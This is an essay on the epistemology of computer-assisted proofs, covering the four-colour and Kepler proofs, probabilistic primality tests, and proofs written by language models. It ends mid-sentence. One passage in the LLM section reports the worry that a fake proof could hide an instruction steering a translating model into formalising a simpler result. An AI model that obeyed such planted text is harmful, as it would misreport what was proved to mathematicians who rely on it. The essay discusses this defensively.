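E. R. Swart stressed that the four-colour proof has a familiar form, the proof by cases. Such a proof shows that the theorem holds if every case on a list has some property, then lists all the cases and confirms that each has it. The list may be short enough to check in one's head or long enough to need a computer. Swart also thought that if the four-colour proof fails to explain its theorem, then no proof by exhaustion explains its theorem. On this view, computers increased the number of cases mathematicians could handle, and no particular number of cases turns a proof into an experiment.

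Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof had an empirical element but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper also relies on a physical process working properly. According to Wong, a philosopher who rejects both sides' reasoning, their point is that Tymoczko's argument would make mathematical proofs typically empirical.

Long human proofs strongly support this point. A reader who reaches page 200 no longer has page 10 in mind, but remembers having checked it. Mathematicians also cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, relying on the testimony of authors and referees. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is an extreme case. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) describes its proof as the work of about a hundred authors,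 spread over more than 10,000 pages and some 500 articles.

Tymoczko's defenders can still point out that people have, in principle, gone through every step of the classification, though no single person has gone through them all, whereas nobody has gone through most of the reducibility calculations. But it is unclear why this should make the four-colour theorem less secure, since computers are better than people at long, repetitive calculations. The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that we know the theorem only a posteriori, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. If Prawitz is right, Tymoczko's conclusion about certainty does not follow from his claim that we know the theorem a posteriori.

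### Burge on relying on a computer

In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge rejected an assumption that Tymoczko shared with Detlefsen and Luker, that relying on a fallible process makes knowledge empirical. Burge distinguished two ways a belief can be in good standing: justification and what he called entitlement. A person who can cite reasons for a belief has a justification. Entitlement does not require being able to cite any, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains.

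Memory is the simplest example. Halfway through a proof, a mathematician remembers proving a lemma the day before and uses it. She relies on the reasoning she remembers, not on an argument that her memory is usually reliable, that she seems to remember proving the lemma, and that it is therefore probably true. Her memory makes that reasoning available without becoming one of its premises, so on Burge's view her knowledge is still a priori. If she learns that she was feverish the day before, she loses her entitlement to rely on the memory, but she did not need evidence of good health to have it.

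Burge extended this to other minds. When we understand what someone tells us, we are entitled to accept it unless we have reason to doubt it, because it appears to come from a rational source. He then extended it to computers that carry out human reasoning. Duede and Davey (2025) defend this last step in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each stage, and it did what they would have done themselves with enough time. They therefore inferred the theorem from the program's reasoning, not from a premise that computers are reliable.

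People can be entitled to trust a computer even though it may malfunction, just as they can be entitled to trust their memories even though they sometimes misremember. A harder case is a sealed box, found in the street, that prints "all configurations reducible" and happens to run exactly Appel and Haken's program. It seems that a passer-by should not believe it, though the reasoning inside is the same. Unlike the passer-by, Appel and Haken knew what their machine was, and they learned this from experience, by writing programs, testing them and looking at the results.

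Duede and Davey answer that tests like these establish that a machine can reason on our behalf, but the tests don't become part of our grounds for the theorem. In the same way, we need eyes to read a proof, but no proof has a premise about eyesight. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody can reason without relying on memory, whereas people came to trust computers gradually and can say why. Mathematicians who defend computer proofs do cite evidence about computers. Thomas concedes that he and his colleagues had not proved their compiler correct or their hardware infallible. He makes a good empirical argument that an error appearing identically on different machines, compilers and operating systems is far less likely than a human error in the same amount of checking.

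Burge can allow that people have empirical support as well as an a priori entitlement, just as someone can add a column of figures twice without turning arithmetic into an experiment. So he gives a good reason to deny that using a computer automatically makes mathematical knowledge empirical. But if a priori knowledge can depend on a machine that might be faulty, the fact that it is a priori is no longer much of a guide to how sure we should be. His argument also covers only programs whose reasoning people understand, so it doesn't settle the case of opaque provers.

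### Proof as a social process

While philosophers asked whether computers could contribute to proofs, some computer scientists hoped to prove that programs were correct. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that this effort would fail because its supporters misunderstood why people believe theorems.

On their account, a proof is first of all a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, who may lose interest or find a mistake. If it survives, it goes through drafts, referees and readers. Those who accept it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other subjects. Confidence builds through this process. Their account cites an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, of which only a tiny fraction are understood and believed by any sizable group.

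One of their examples concerns two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese withdrew to reconsider. De Millo and his coauthors took this to show that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence, particularly if it consists of calculation.

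They argued that a formal verification of a program could never go through such a process, because it would be long and shallow, and nobody would read it, let alone sketch it for a friend. They also pointed out that the requirements for a program start out informal, so no formal proof can show that the specification captures them. And real programs change constantly, so a verification would soon be out of date. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail" and that an automatic verifier would never report success for any real program.

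That prediction was wrong. By 2009, as Asperti and colleagues report, people had verified sophisticated hardware components, optimising compilers and parts of operating systems. Researchers later tested one of these compilers, CompCert, alongside others by generating random programs and looking for any that were translated incorrectly. A reader's comment on *A Polemical Overreach* (Lipton, 2019), a retrospective by one of the three authors, quotes their results. The researchers had found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tried, but after about six years of processor time they had found none in CompCert's verified part.

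The three authors wrongly assumed that people must read a verification before it can give them confidence. W. D. Maurer had already objected in 1979 that programmers trust the machine code a compiler produces even though nobody reads it. The authors also overestimated the length of formal proofs. They imagined writing everything out from first principles, which might take thousands of pages for a single theorem, but a proof assistant can check a proof that cites earlier theorems without repeating their proofs.

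They were right about specifications. Maurer himself accepted that showing that a program is correct takes a formal step, from the specification to the program, and an informal one, from what people want to the specification. Verification of large software systems also remained rare. Lipton's retrospective quotes Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist, saying so forty years later.

### A simpler proof and a formal one

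Appel and Haken's proof did poorly in the social process that De Millo and his coauthors described. It was famous, but few people had read it closely. The most thorough check Thomas knew of was by Ulrich Schmidt, a master's student in the 1980s, who got through about 40 percent of the discharging part in the year he had. Schmidt found an error, which Appel and Haken corrected, and rumours spread that the proof had collapsed.

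In 1993 four graph theorists set out to satisfy themselves that the four-colour theorem was true. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997) recount in *The Four-Colour Theorem* that they soon gave up reading the original proof. To check reducibility, they would have had to enter some 1,400 configurations into a computer by hand. The part that people were supposed to check disturbed them more, because as far as they knew nobody had independently checked all of it. They decided that producing their own proof would be easier and more fun.

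Their proof had the same structure but was smaller, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, compared with 487 rules in the original by Thomas's count. They also wrote out the hand-checkable part in a formal language, in about 13,000 lines that a person could check in a few months and a computer in a few minutes. Two of Thomas's students and a student in Slovenia wrote separate programs that confirmed the results. But fewer configurations do not always make a proof simpler. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses 2,822, all of which pass the most straightforward test for reducibility, while the 1997 proof needs a second, more delicate test for some of its configurations.

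These developments undermine Tymoczko's picture of a traditional proof whose one weak spot was the computer's work. By the 1990s the experts were more worried about the part done by humans, and they responded by giving more of the work to computers.

A person still had to judge that the programs did what the written argument required, and rerunning them would not reveal a mistake in that judgement. Lipton (2023), in *Four and More Colors of Mathematics*, dates the next step to 2004, when Georges Gonthier put the whole proof into a formal verification system. Gonthier started from the 1997 proof and used Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. He formalised both the general argument and the programs, so the system also checked that the programs established what the argument needed. Instead of trusting separate programs written for this one theorem, a sceptic now had to trust only the kernel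 of a proof assistant that people also used for many other purposes, and the computer it ran on.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. Like the four-colour proof, it reduced an infinite problem to a large but finite number of cases and left many of them to a computer. Its calculations were in one respect harder to trust than those of the four-colour programs of the 1990s, which used only whole numbers. Hales had to establish inequalities between quantities that a computer can only approximate, so his programs had to keep track of rounding errors.

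The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof an exceptionally long review. Asperti and colleagues recount that after three years the referees believed it was correct but could not check it thoroughly. Many parts were low-level calculations with no general idea behind them to help a reader judge whether they were plausible. Mathematicians commonly described the referees as 99 percent certain. The journal published a shortened version in 2005 and put the code and data on its website without reviewing them. Another journal published a full version.

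Referees seldom check every line of a proof. They test its main ideas against what they know, and use those ideas to decide which details need attention. Hales's referees had difficulty because this method was of little use on his proof, and more time would not have helped them much.

Hales responded by starting Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. *Science* described him at the time as part of an extremely small minority of mathematicians who had learned about proof assistants, and quoted the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, who said of mathematicians, "they don't believe it". The project finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years.

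Flyspeck removed the doubt that the referees had reported, but it did not make the proof easier to survey. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) states that the formal proof expands into hundreds of millions of elementary inferences when the kernel checks it. At a thousand inferences an hour, a full-time reader would need about fifty years for every hundred million. For Tymoczko, a person who accepts the theorem because the kernel accepted the proof still relies on a machine, so the formal proofs did not settle his question about a priori knowledge. Formalization did change how much could go wrong and where. For both theorems, a reader now has to trust a formal statement, a general-purpose kernel and the hardware, rather than a large body of unique programs and partly checked text.

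It also did little for understanding, and Thurston had been bothered by how little understanding the four-colour proof provided. Duede and Davey note that people still cannot check any proof of that theorem without a computer. Lipton contrasts Hales's result with Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. Several people understood her proof within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted it to twenty-four dimensions.

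## Probabilistic proofs and evidence that depends on trust, 1976 to 2009

Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relies on computer calculations, and if these ran as intended, the theorem is true. Michael Rabin's 1980 test for prime numbers, based on work Gary Miller published in 1976, gives no such guarantee. Because it relies on random choices, it can run perfectly and still identify a composite number as prime, though the user can make the chance of this as small as they like. Philosophers have used the test to ask what mathematicians want from a proof besides a high degree of certainty.

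### The Miller–Rabin test

To test an odd number n:

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2ᵛ × u, where u is odd.
2. Pick a number a, called the base, at random between 2 and n − 2.
3. Divide aᵘ by n and take the remainder. If it is 1 or n − 1, then n passes the round.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder, divide by n and take the new remainder, up to v − 1 times. If n − 1 appears, n passes. If it never appears, n is composite, and a is a witness to this.

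A prime passes every round. If n is prime, a to the power n − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, so the chain of squares ends at 1. The only remainders whose squares also leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1, so the chain must either start at 1 or reach n − 1 just before its first 1.

For n = 91, n − 1 is 2 × 45, so u = 45 and no squaring is needed. When a = 2, the number 2¹² = 4096 = 45 × 91 + 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by 91, so 2⁴⁵ leaves the same remainder as 2⁹ = 512, which is 57. So 91 is composite, though the calculation does not give its factors, 7 and 13. When a = 9, the remainder of 9⁴⁵ is 1 because 9³ = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, so 91 passes.

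The composite number 91 passes the test for 18 of the 90 bases from 1 to 90. Rabin proved that a composite number passes one random round with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 40 independent rounds with probability at most 4⁻⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. For most composite numbers, the probability of passing one round is far below 1/4. Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, give the example of 42,799, which passes for only about 2 percent of bases.

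### What the error bound means

The bound limits the probability that a composite number passes the test. A tester wants to know how likely it is that a number that passed is composite, which also depends on how common primes were among the candidates.

Suppose someone tests a million numbers, of which 1,000 are prime, and each composite number has the maximum 1/4 chance of passing a round. After five rounds, all 1,000 primes and about 976 of the 999,000 composites (999,000 ÷ 4⁵) have passed. Nearly half the numbers that passed are composite, even though each composite had less than one chance in a thousand of passing. After 40 rounds, the expected number of composites left is below 10⁻¹⁸, so almost certainly only the primes remain. But if the original list had contained no primes, any number that passed would be composite, however many rounds it had passed.

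The two probabilities are easy to confuse. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that if people certified a billion primes with 25 rounds each, the expected number of mistakes would be less than one in a million. Beauchemin and colleagues agree, but point out that this is true because most composite numbers are much easier to catch than the 1/4 bound guarantees, and does not follow from the bound alone.

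Any particular number either is prime or isn't, so "probability" here measures how confident someone should be that it is prime. For this reason, Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, objects to calling a number that has passed a probabilistic primality test "a probable prime". The term suggests a kind of number, but having passed the test is only a fact about the number's history.

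### Fallis's argument

People encrypt data with numbers that have passed such tests, but mathematicians do not accept the result as a proof. The computer scientist David Harel wrote that very probable answers would do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", but apparently not for mathematics.

In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason for this refusal, meaning no good reason to do with gaining knowledge or avoiding error. He argued that each aim he considered as an explanation either fails to exclude probabilistic proofs or also excludes proofs that mathematicians accept. His *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002) extends the argument and quotes Harel.

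One possible aim of requiring a proof is to avoid error. The most basic way to prove that a number is prime is trial division, which means trying to divide it by every number up to its square root. For a twenty-digit number, this can take billions of divisions, while 40 rounds of the probabilistic Miller–Rabin test take a few thousand multiplications. The longer calculation leaves many more opportunities for arithmetic mistakes, so the probabilistic test can be more reliable overall. Fallis argued that reliability therefore cannot be what mathematicians require, since they accept trial division as a proof. In 2002 three computer scientists found a test that also gives a proof and is much faster than trial division.

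Long proofs support the same point. Fallis thought that the classification of finite simple groups almost certainly contained some invalid steps, even if experts could repair them. Bernstein, in *Proofs*, asks what evidence anyone has for estimates of how often published proofs are wrong. Fallis's argument works without an exact rate, because it requires only that some accepted proofs are riskier than a careful run of the test, which is hard to deny. But the risk of error in such a run is much greater than 8 × 10⁻²⁵, because the program could have a bug or the numbers might not be random.

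Another possible aim is to use methods that cannot go wrong if people carry them out correctly. Trial division meets this standard, but Miller–Rabin does not. Fallis answered that published proofs often leave out steps, so even a proof without mistakes may not guarantee its conclusion as written. For example, Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first full proof in 1939. Fallis's reply is weaker here, because logicians could fill Gödel's gap with further deduction, whereas adding detail to 40 passed rounds of Miller–Rabin cannot produce a deduction that the number is prime. Fallis later conceded that mathematicians might value such a guarantee for its own sake, but he could not see what they gained from it if their overall risk of error was higher.

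He also considered whether deductive proofs make it easier to find mistakes later. A reader can recheck a deductive proof, but no one found the flaw in Kempe's for eleven years. Someone who doubts a Miller–Rabin result can run more rounds, and if the number is composite, they will probably find a witness quickly. Understanding can't be what mathematicians require, since they accept trial division, which doesn't explain why a number is prime either.

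### Easwaran's reply

Pollack (1997) had already suggested a different answer in *More on conclusiveness of proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Colleagues can discuss a conventional proof, but to believe a probabilistic one, he wrote, "I must watch you flip the coins", because someone who writes down the results could just as well have selected them. Fallis (1997), replying under the same title, argued that this was a special case of trusting that a computer had done what it was supposed to do, as people also had to for the four-colour theorem.

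Easwaran developed a worry like Pollack's into a criterion. He granted all of Fallis's points about reliability and proposed that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without having to know how the author produced them. It may leave gaps, provided that they don't keep experts from being convinced.

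A list of passed rounds does not meet this standard, as the example of 91 shows. Suppose an author correctly reports that 91 passed with bases 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 22. A reader can confirm all six calculations but cannot tell from the report how the author chose the bases. If the author chose them at random, the report is strong evidence that 91 is prime, since a composite number would pass all six rounds at most once in 4,096 attempts. If the author tried many bases and kept the ones that worked, the report is worthless as evidence.

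The trick also works for larger numbers. The composite number 3,215,031,751 passes the test for almost a quarter of bases, so someone could expect to compile a list of 40 passed rounds after about 160 attempts.

One remedy would be to fix the bases in advance, perhaps by taking them from the digits of π. Easwaran replied that an author who can't choose the bases may still be able to choose the number. If everyone agreed to use 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, a dishonest author could pick 3,215,031,751, a composite number that passes with all four. Shipman (1998), in *Probabilistic proofs*, had answered a similar worry from the computer scientist Stephen Cook by saying that referees would use their own random numbers and expose the cheat.

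A list of passed rounds is sometimes a proof. According to Beauchemin and colleagues, no composite number below 25 billion passes with all four of the bases 2, 5, 7 and 13. A number in this range that passes all four is therefore prime, and it doesn't matter why the author chose those bases. For a much larger number, passing the same four rounds is only evidence that it is prime.

A witness is different because anyone can check it, however it was found. For example, 2⁴⁵ leaves remainder 57 on division by 91, which proves that 91 is composite even if the author tried a thousand bases to find one that worked. Fallis's main example from 1997 has the same asymmetry. It uses DNA to look for a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. The experimenter represents the points and connections by strands of DNA, mixes them, and removes all the strands that do not encode such a route.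 If a strand remains, its sequence gives a route that anyone can check. If none remains, there is probably no route, but readers have to trust the experimenter's account of what happened in the test tube.

Easwaran thought that transferability benefits the mathematical community more than any individual. A mathematician working alone would not need it, but in a community it means that no result depends on anyone's authority and that later readers with stricter standards can recheck the argument. Other sciences do without it, and he left open whether mathematicians should insist on it.

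### Objections to transferability

Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, objected that readers can run the test themselves. An author could write that 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1 is prime, as the reader can confirm with as many random rounds as they like. The numbers the author picked are a historical detail that no reader needs to verify. Easwaran had already replied to this suggestion that the reader's run would have different steps, so the author's proof would not have transferred. Jackson answered that ordinary proofs do not meet that standard either. If a paper says that 3/10 is less than 4/13, one reader will cross-multiply and another will compare decimals. He added that if we let readers use only deduction, we assume from the start that deduction is better.

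Jackson is right that a reader can become convinced without trusting the author, but the new evidence comes from her own run rather than the author's text. If she sends her list of rounds to a colleague, the colleague has to trust her or do a new run. With a deductive proof, the colleague can check the same pages she did.

In 2011, Fallis accepted in reply that the shared aims of mathematicians matter to their choice of methods, but denied that the aims served by transferability explain why they reject probabilistic proofs completely. A remark from the earlier debate suggests why someone might agree with him. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis (1998) pointed out that a scientific paper is not convincing evidence by itself either, since its author might have faked the data, yet scientists still reach consensus.

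Accepted proofs may not always be transferable. Grigori Perelman received credit for proving the Poincaré conjecture, although Bruce Kleiner and John Lott examined his papers in detail and found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments. They found no serious problem that his own methods could not correct. A strict version of Easwaran's criterion would exclude such proofs, because readers have to add work. But Kleiner and Lott could find the mistakes by reading the papers, and did not need to know how Perelman had arrived at his argument.

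Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, defends the refusal on grounds other than trust. Suppose an urn's balls are either all white or more than three-quarters black. We draw many balls, putting each one back, and every ball we draw is white. If we know that all the balls in the urn are white, we also know that the next one drawn will not be black. Most philosophers deny that we can know this from the odds alone, just as they deny that the holder of a lottery ticket knows it will lose. Hamami argues that we are in the same position when a number passes the Miller–Rabin test, so we know only that it is very probably prime.

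Hamami's conclusion applies even to someone who ran the test honestly herself. It depends on the view that we can't know a lottery ticket will lose. Someone could raise a similar worry about long proofs, since mathematicians know that some of those are wrong too. The conclusion is also only about knowledge. Hamami allows that the test may make it rational to believe that a number is prime.

### Evidence in the text and evidence from the process

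Easwaran's argument separates two kinds of evidence, whatever mathematicians should accept. Evidence is in the text if a competent reader can confirm that it supports the conclusion without knowing how anyone produced the text. Cole's factors and the witness 2 for 91 are examples. Evidence comes from the process if its strength depends on how the text came about, such as whether the author chose the bases at random. One test is to suppose that a liar wrote the text after discarding a million failed attempts. The factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 would be as good as before, but the list of passed rounds would no longer support the conclusion.

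The same proof can provide both kinds of evidence. A reader who has worked through it has the evidence in the text, while one who believes it because a careful author wrote it has evidence from the process.

A formal proof is written so that a stranger can check it. In the 1997 exchange, Pollack said that Appel and Haken's proof did not convince him, but that he could be convinced if a program wrote out a formal one. Nobody would gain much confidence by reading the formal proof, but sceptics could write their own checkers, which need only a few hundred lines if the logical rules are simple. Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022) calls this the de Bruijn criterion, under which the proof assistant stores the whole low-level proof so that an independent program can check it. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is short enough for people to read in full, at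 fewer than 500 lines according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*.

For a reader who can rerun the checker, then, the evidence is in the text, although she needs a machine to examine it. She doesn't have to trust the author, and it does not matter how many failed attempts came before the proof. Selecting a proof because it passes is harmless in a way that selecting bases is not, because a sound checker rejects every invalid proof, however many someone submits. (If the checker has a flaw, a long enough search may find a false proof that exploits it.)

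A reader who checks a proof by machine has to trust her own computer, but she can do that without trusting the person who sent her the proof. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, acknowledges that machine-checked mathematics depends on empirical knowledge of the physical world, and he thinks informal mathematics does not.

A reader who lacks the file, the computing power or the skill to rerun the checker has only a report that the proof passed. For her this is evidence from the process, like a report that a number passed 40 random rounds, and she has reason to ask who ran the check, with what software, and whether anyone else has repeated it. She can give the report more weight if the file is public, since anyone with the means could expose a false report. If a company announces that Lean has accepted a proof but doesn't release the file, all outsiders have only the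 company's report, including those with the skill and computing power to run the check.

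## What kind of knowledge a language model's proof gives, 2024 to 2026

When a company releases the file behind an announced proof, outsiders no longer depend on the company's report. Even then, some philosophers and mathematicians doubt that a proof from a language model can give the same kind of knowledge as a proof from a person. A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Nobody, including the company that built it, can say how it gets from a problem to a proof.

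### How these proofs differ from the four-colour computation

Duede and Davey call a program like Appel and Haken's mathematically transparent. Following the philosopher Kathleen Creel, they require that people know the procedure the program follows and can see how its code carries out that procedure. A program that trains a neural network meets both conditions, and students write such programs as exercises. The trained network meets neither, because its developers can print out the numbers that determine its behaviour but cannot work out from them a method for solving problems.

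Suppose someone trained a network to judge whether maps can be coloured with four colours. It never made a mistake in testing, and it approved every map on Appel and Haken's list. In Duede and Davey's view this would be strong evidence, but nobody could say how the network had judged any of the maps. (They describe Appel and Haken's program as checking whether 1,834 maps could be four-coloured. It actually checked whether configurations were reducible, but their argument doesn't depend on this.)

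A language model differs from this imaginary network because it writes out an argument that people can read. But good writing is a poor guide to whether the argument is correct. Here is a standard proof that √3 is irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of two whole numbers:

Suppose √3 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 3b², so 3 divides a², and therefore 3 divides a. Write a = 3c. Then b² = 3c², so 3 divides b as well. This contradicts the assumption that a/b was in lowest terms.

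If we replace every 3 with an 8, the text reads just as well, but it is no longer a proof, because 8 can divide a² without dividing a. For example, 8 divides 4², which is 16, but does not divide 4. The conclusion that √8 is irrational is still true. If we use 9 instead, the same text leads to the false conclusion that √9, which is 3, is irrational. Tanswell and Berg (2025) report in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that early models reliably reproduced the well-known proof for √2 but often failed when asked about √3, √8 or √23.

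Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* describes a student who asked Google's Gemini whether orthogonal matrices, the grids of numbers that represent rotations and reflections, form a subspace. In a subspace, adding two members or multiplying one by a number always gives another member. Gemini defined both terms correctly and then answered yes, with a reason for each part. But doubling a rotation matrix gives a matrix that also doubles every length, so it is no longer a rotation or a reflection.

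An example will help in comparing the objections to such proofs. Suppose a model writes a page-long proof of a new theorem. The proof is correct and readable, and an expert checks every line and finds no errors.

### An opaque prover with a transparent checker

Duede and Davey agree with Burge that people can know a theorem a priori by relying on a computer, provided that it carries out reasoning they understand. They extend this to language models as follows:

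1. A trained model is not transparent, so we cannot treat it as doing our reasoning for us.
2. If it only reports that a theorem is true, its record of success gives us at most inductive evidence.
3. If it writes a proof that a person can check, whoever checks it knows the theorem a priori. This knowledge comes from the checking, not directly from the model.
4. If the proof is too long for anyone to check but is in a formal language, we can run a checker that works as a person would. We could say at any moment that it was, for example, confirming that inference 15,435 correctly applies a rule of logic.
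5. The checker's report then gives us a priori knowledge that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true.

An example of the third step is a puzzle about lists of eight digits, each of them 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to collect as many lists as possible without including three different ones whose digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In 2023 researchers had a language model write and repeatedly revise programs that built such collections, which raised the record from 496 lists to 512. Nobody could follow how the model came up with its programs, but the collection is easy to test. Any two lists determine the third that would break the rule, so a checker only has to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that this third list is not in the collection.

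The expert with the page-long proof is also in this position. She knows the theorem because she has followed the argument, so the model's opacity makes no difference. It would matter only to someone who trusted the model instead of checking the proof, and the same would be true if a person had written the proof. Burge considered a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand, and thought the genius's track record could give others only inductive grounds for belief.

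The last two steps are less secure because a checker may be transparent to some people and not to others. Appel and Haken understood their own program. Most mathematicians who hear that Lean has accepted a proof have never read Lean's kernel and could not say what it was doing at any given moment. On a strict reading of Duede and Davey's condition, those who understand the checker gain a priori knowledge, and everyone else relies on their testimony. But most people who believe the four-colour theorem are in the same position, so the problem is not specific to AI.

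### Whether a model uses our concepts

Tanswell and Berg hold that the justification we get from a language model's proofs "can never be properly mathematical", however reliable the models become. They don't deny that it could be good evidence. An expert's word can be excellent evidence for a theorem, and so can forty rounds of the Miller–Rabin test, but mathematicians do not count either as a proof. Their main argument adapts a puzzle about following rules that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein:

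1. A model learns from a finite number of examples.
2. Any finite set of examples fits many different rules. Kripke's invented operation "quus", for instance, agrees with addition until the numbers become larger than any that people have used so far, and then gives a different answer.
3. However well a model has done, it may therefore have picked up a rule that departs from ours in a case nobody has tried. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5.
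4. Past success can make it very likely that the model's next proof is correct, but this is the same kind of assurance that a probabilistic test gives.

People also learn from a finite number of examples, so the argument seems to apply to human mathematicians too. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in this way and are easy to correct when they do. They compare language models to an alien intelligence, and add that models already respond in strange and unpredictable ways. They therefore see their worry as specific to this technology, not as general scepticism.

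This is a good argument against believing a theorem just because a model has been right before, but it has much less force against a proof that someone has read. For example, a one-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Even if the model that wrote it had learned quus instead of addition, the reader would take "+" to mean addition, and the proof she read would be valid. If quus ever led the model to write 2 + 2 = 5, she would see an ordinary mistake. Tanswell and Berg largely accept this. They say it seems reasonable that a model's proof can give mathematical justification if people can check it as they check any other, but they doubt that people can.

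### Whether people can check the proofs

Their doubt draws on the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur". In a "reverse centaur", the machine does the main work and a person watches for its errors, like a driver supervising a car's autopilot. People are bad at this because it is hard to stay alert for something that rarely happens.

Tanswell and Berg think that proofs from language models are especially hard to check. Referees can start from a proof's main ideas partly because they know what kinds of mistakes people tend to make. A model's mistakes can be anywhere, including in routine passages that no competent mathematician would get wrong. The fluent style also suggests an author who is writing in good faith and knows the subject. As models improve, errors become rarer, so it gets harder to stay alert for them. Tanswell and Berg conclude that the possibility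 of checking a proof of any considerable complexity in the traditional way is "largely a mirage".

This objection doesn't apply to the page-long proof, because the expert can check every line instead of deciding which ones to trust. It applies in varying degrees to longer proofs, including those by human colleagues. An author's reputation can make readers careless in much the same way as a model's fluency can. Riehl quotes Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist who found mistakes in his own published papers. He wrote that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

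The point about rarer errors is also weaker than it looks, because a reader who checks less carefully can still end up with fewer false proofs. Suppose that one in ten of a model's proofs is wrong, and that she catches nine-tenths of the wrong ones. Then one proof in 100 is wrong and gets past her. If a better model is wrong once in 1,000 proofs, and she is so bored that she catches only half the wrong ones, that falls to one proof in 2,000. Tanswell and Berg could answer that reliability was never the issue, but then it is unclear why the difficulty of checking matters, since a careless check does harm by missing errors.

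Riehl proposes a stricter rule for original mathematics from AI systems, under which mathematicians should not count a text as a proof unless it comes with a formal version of all its definitions, theorems and proofs. A proof assistant must accept the formal version, and expert referees must examine both texts. By this rule, the page-long proof would not count as a proof until someone had formalized it, even though an expert had already checked every line. The rule makes more sense as a policy for journals. Riehl edits one in a field where papers are long and hard to referee, and few of them will get as close a check as the page-long proof did.

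### Translating a proof for a computer to check

If people are poor checkers, a model could translate the proof into a formal language for a proof assistant to check. Tanswell and Berg argue that people would still have to check the translation, because it also comes from a language model.

A proof assistant may reject the formal version of a correct proof because the model translated it badly. It may also accept a formal version that doesn't prove the original theorem, because the model translated the theorem into something trivial or added an assumption. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A model that allowed zero could produce a formally correct proof that the theorem is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

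Tanswell and Berg also worry about cheating. Someone who wanted credit for a theorem could hide an instruction in a fake proof, telling the translating model to output a formal proof of some simpler result. A person could check the formal proof for such tricks, but she would again be a reverse centaur, and the text would be even harder to read.

Tanswell and Berg are right that a rejection proves little, but their argument about acceptance conflates two uses of formalization. How the model translated each line matters to someone checking whether a particular informal proof is correct. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the informal proof. She needs to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem she had in mind, which she can do without reading the formal proof. They quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who says that a model's unreliability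 does not matter if people have already stated the theorem and the model only has to supply a formal proof.

Most of their worries then become easier to handle. If a hidden instruction led a model to prove the wrong theorem, comparing the proved statement with the intended one would reveal it. If a model had learned quus instead of addition, that mistake would not get a bad proof accepted, because the proof assistant uses its own library's definition of addition. The objection remains stronger when the theorem depends on long or unfamiliar definitions, because these are hard to check.

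### Arguments that look like proofs

Tanswell and Berg rely on the idea of a properly mathematical justification, but they don't settle what it requires. De Toffoli (2021) offers an answer in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, starting from the mistakes of careful mathematicians. In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for a result about surfaces in three-dimensional spaces, now called Dehn's lemma. Mathematicians accepted it and used it to prove other results until 1929, when Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap. Nobody published a correct proof until 1957. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and a gap was found within months. He worked for another year with his former student Richard Taylor to repair it.

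If only a genuine proof could justify belief in a theorem, Dehn would have been no more justified than a reckless amateur who never showed his argument to anyone. De Toffoli thinks this is implausible. She therefore bases justification on what she calls simil-proofs, arguments that look like proofs to the relevant experts. An argument is a simil-proof if it meets three conditions:

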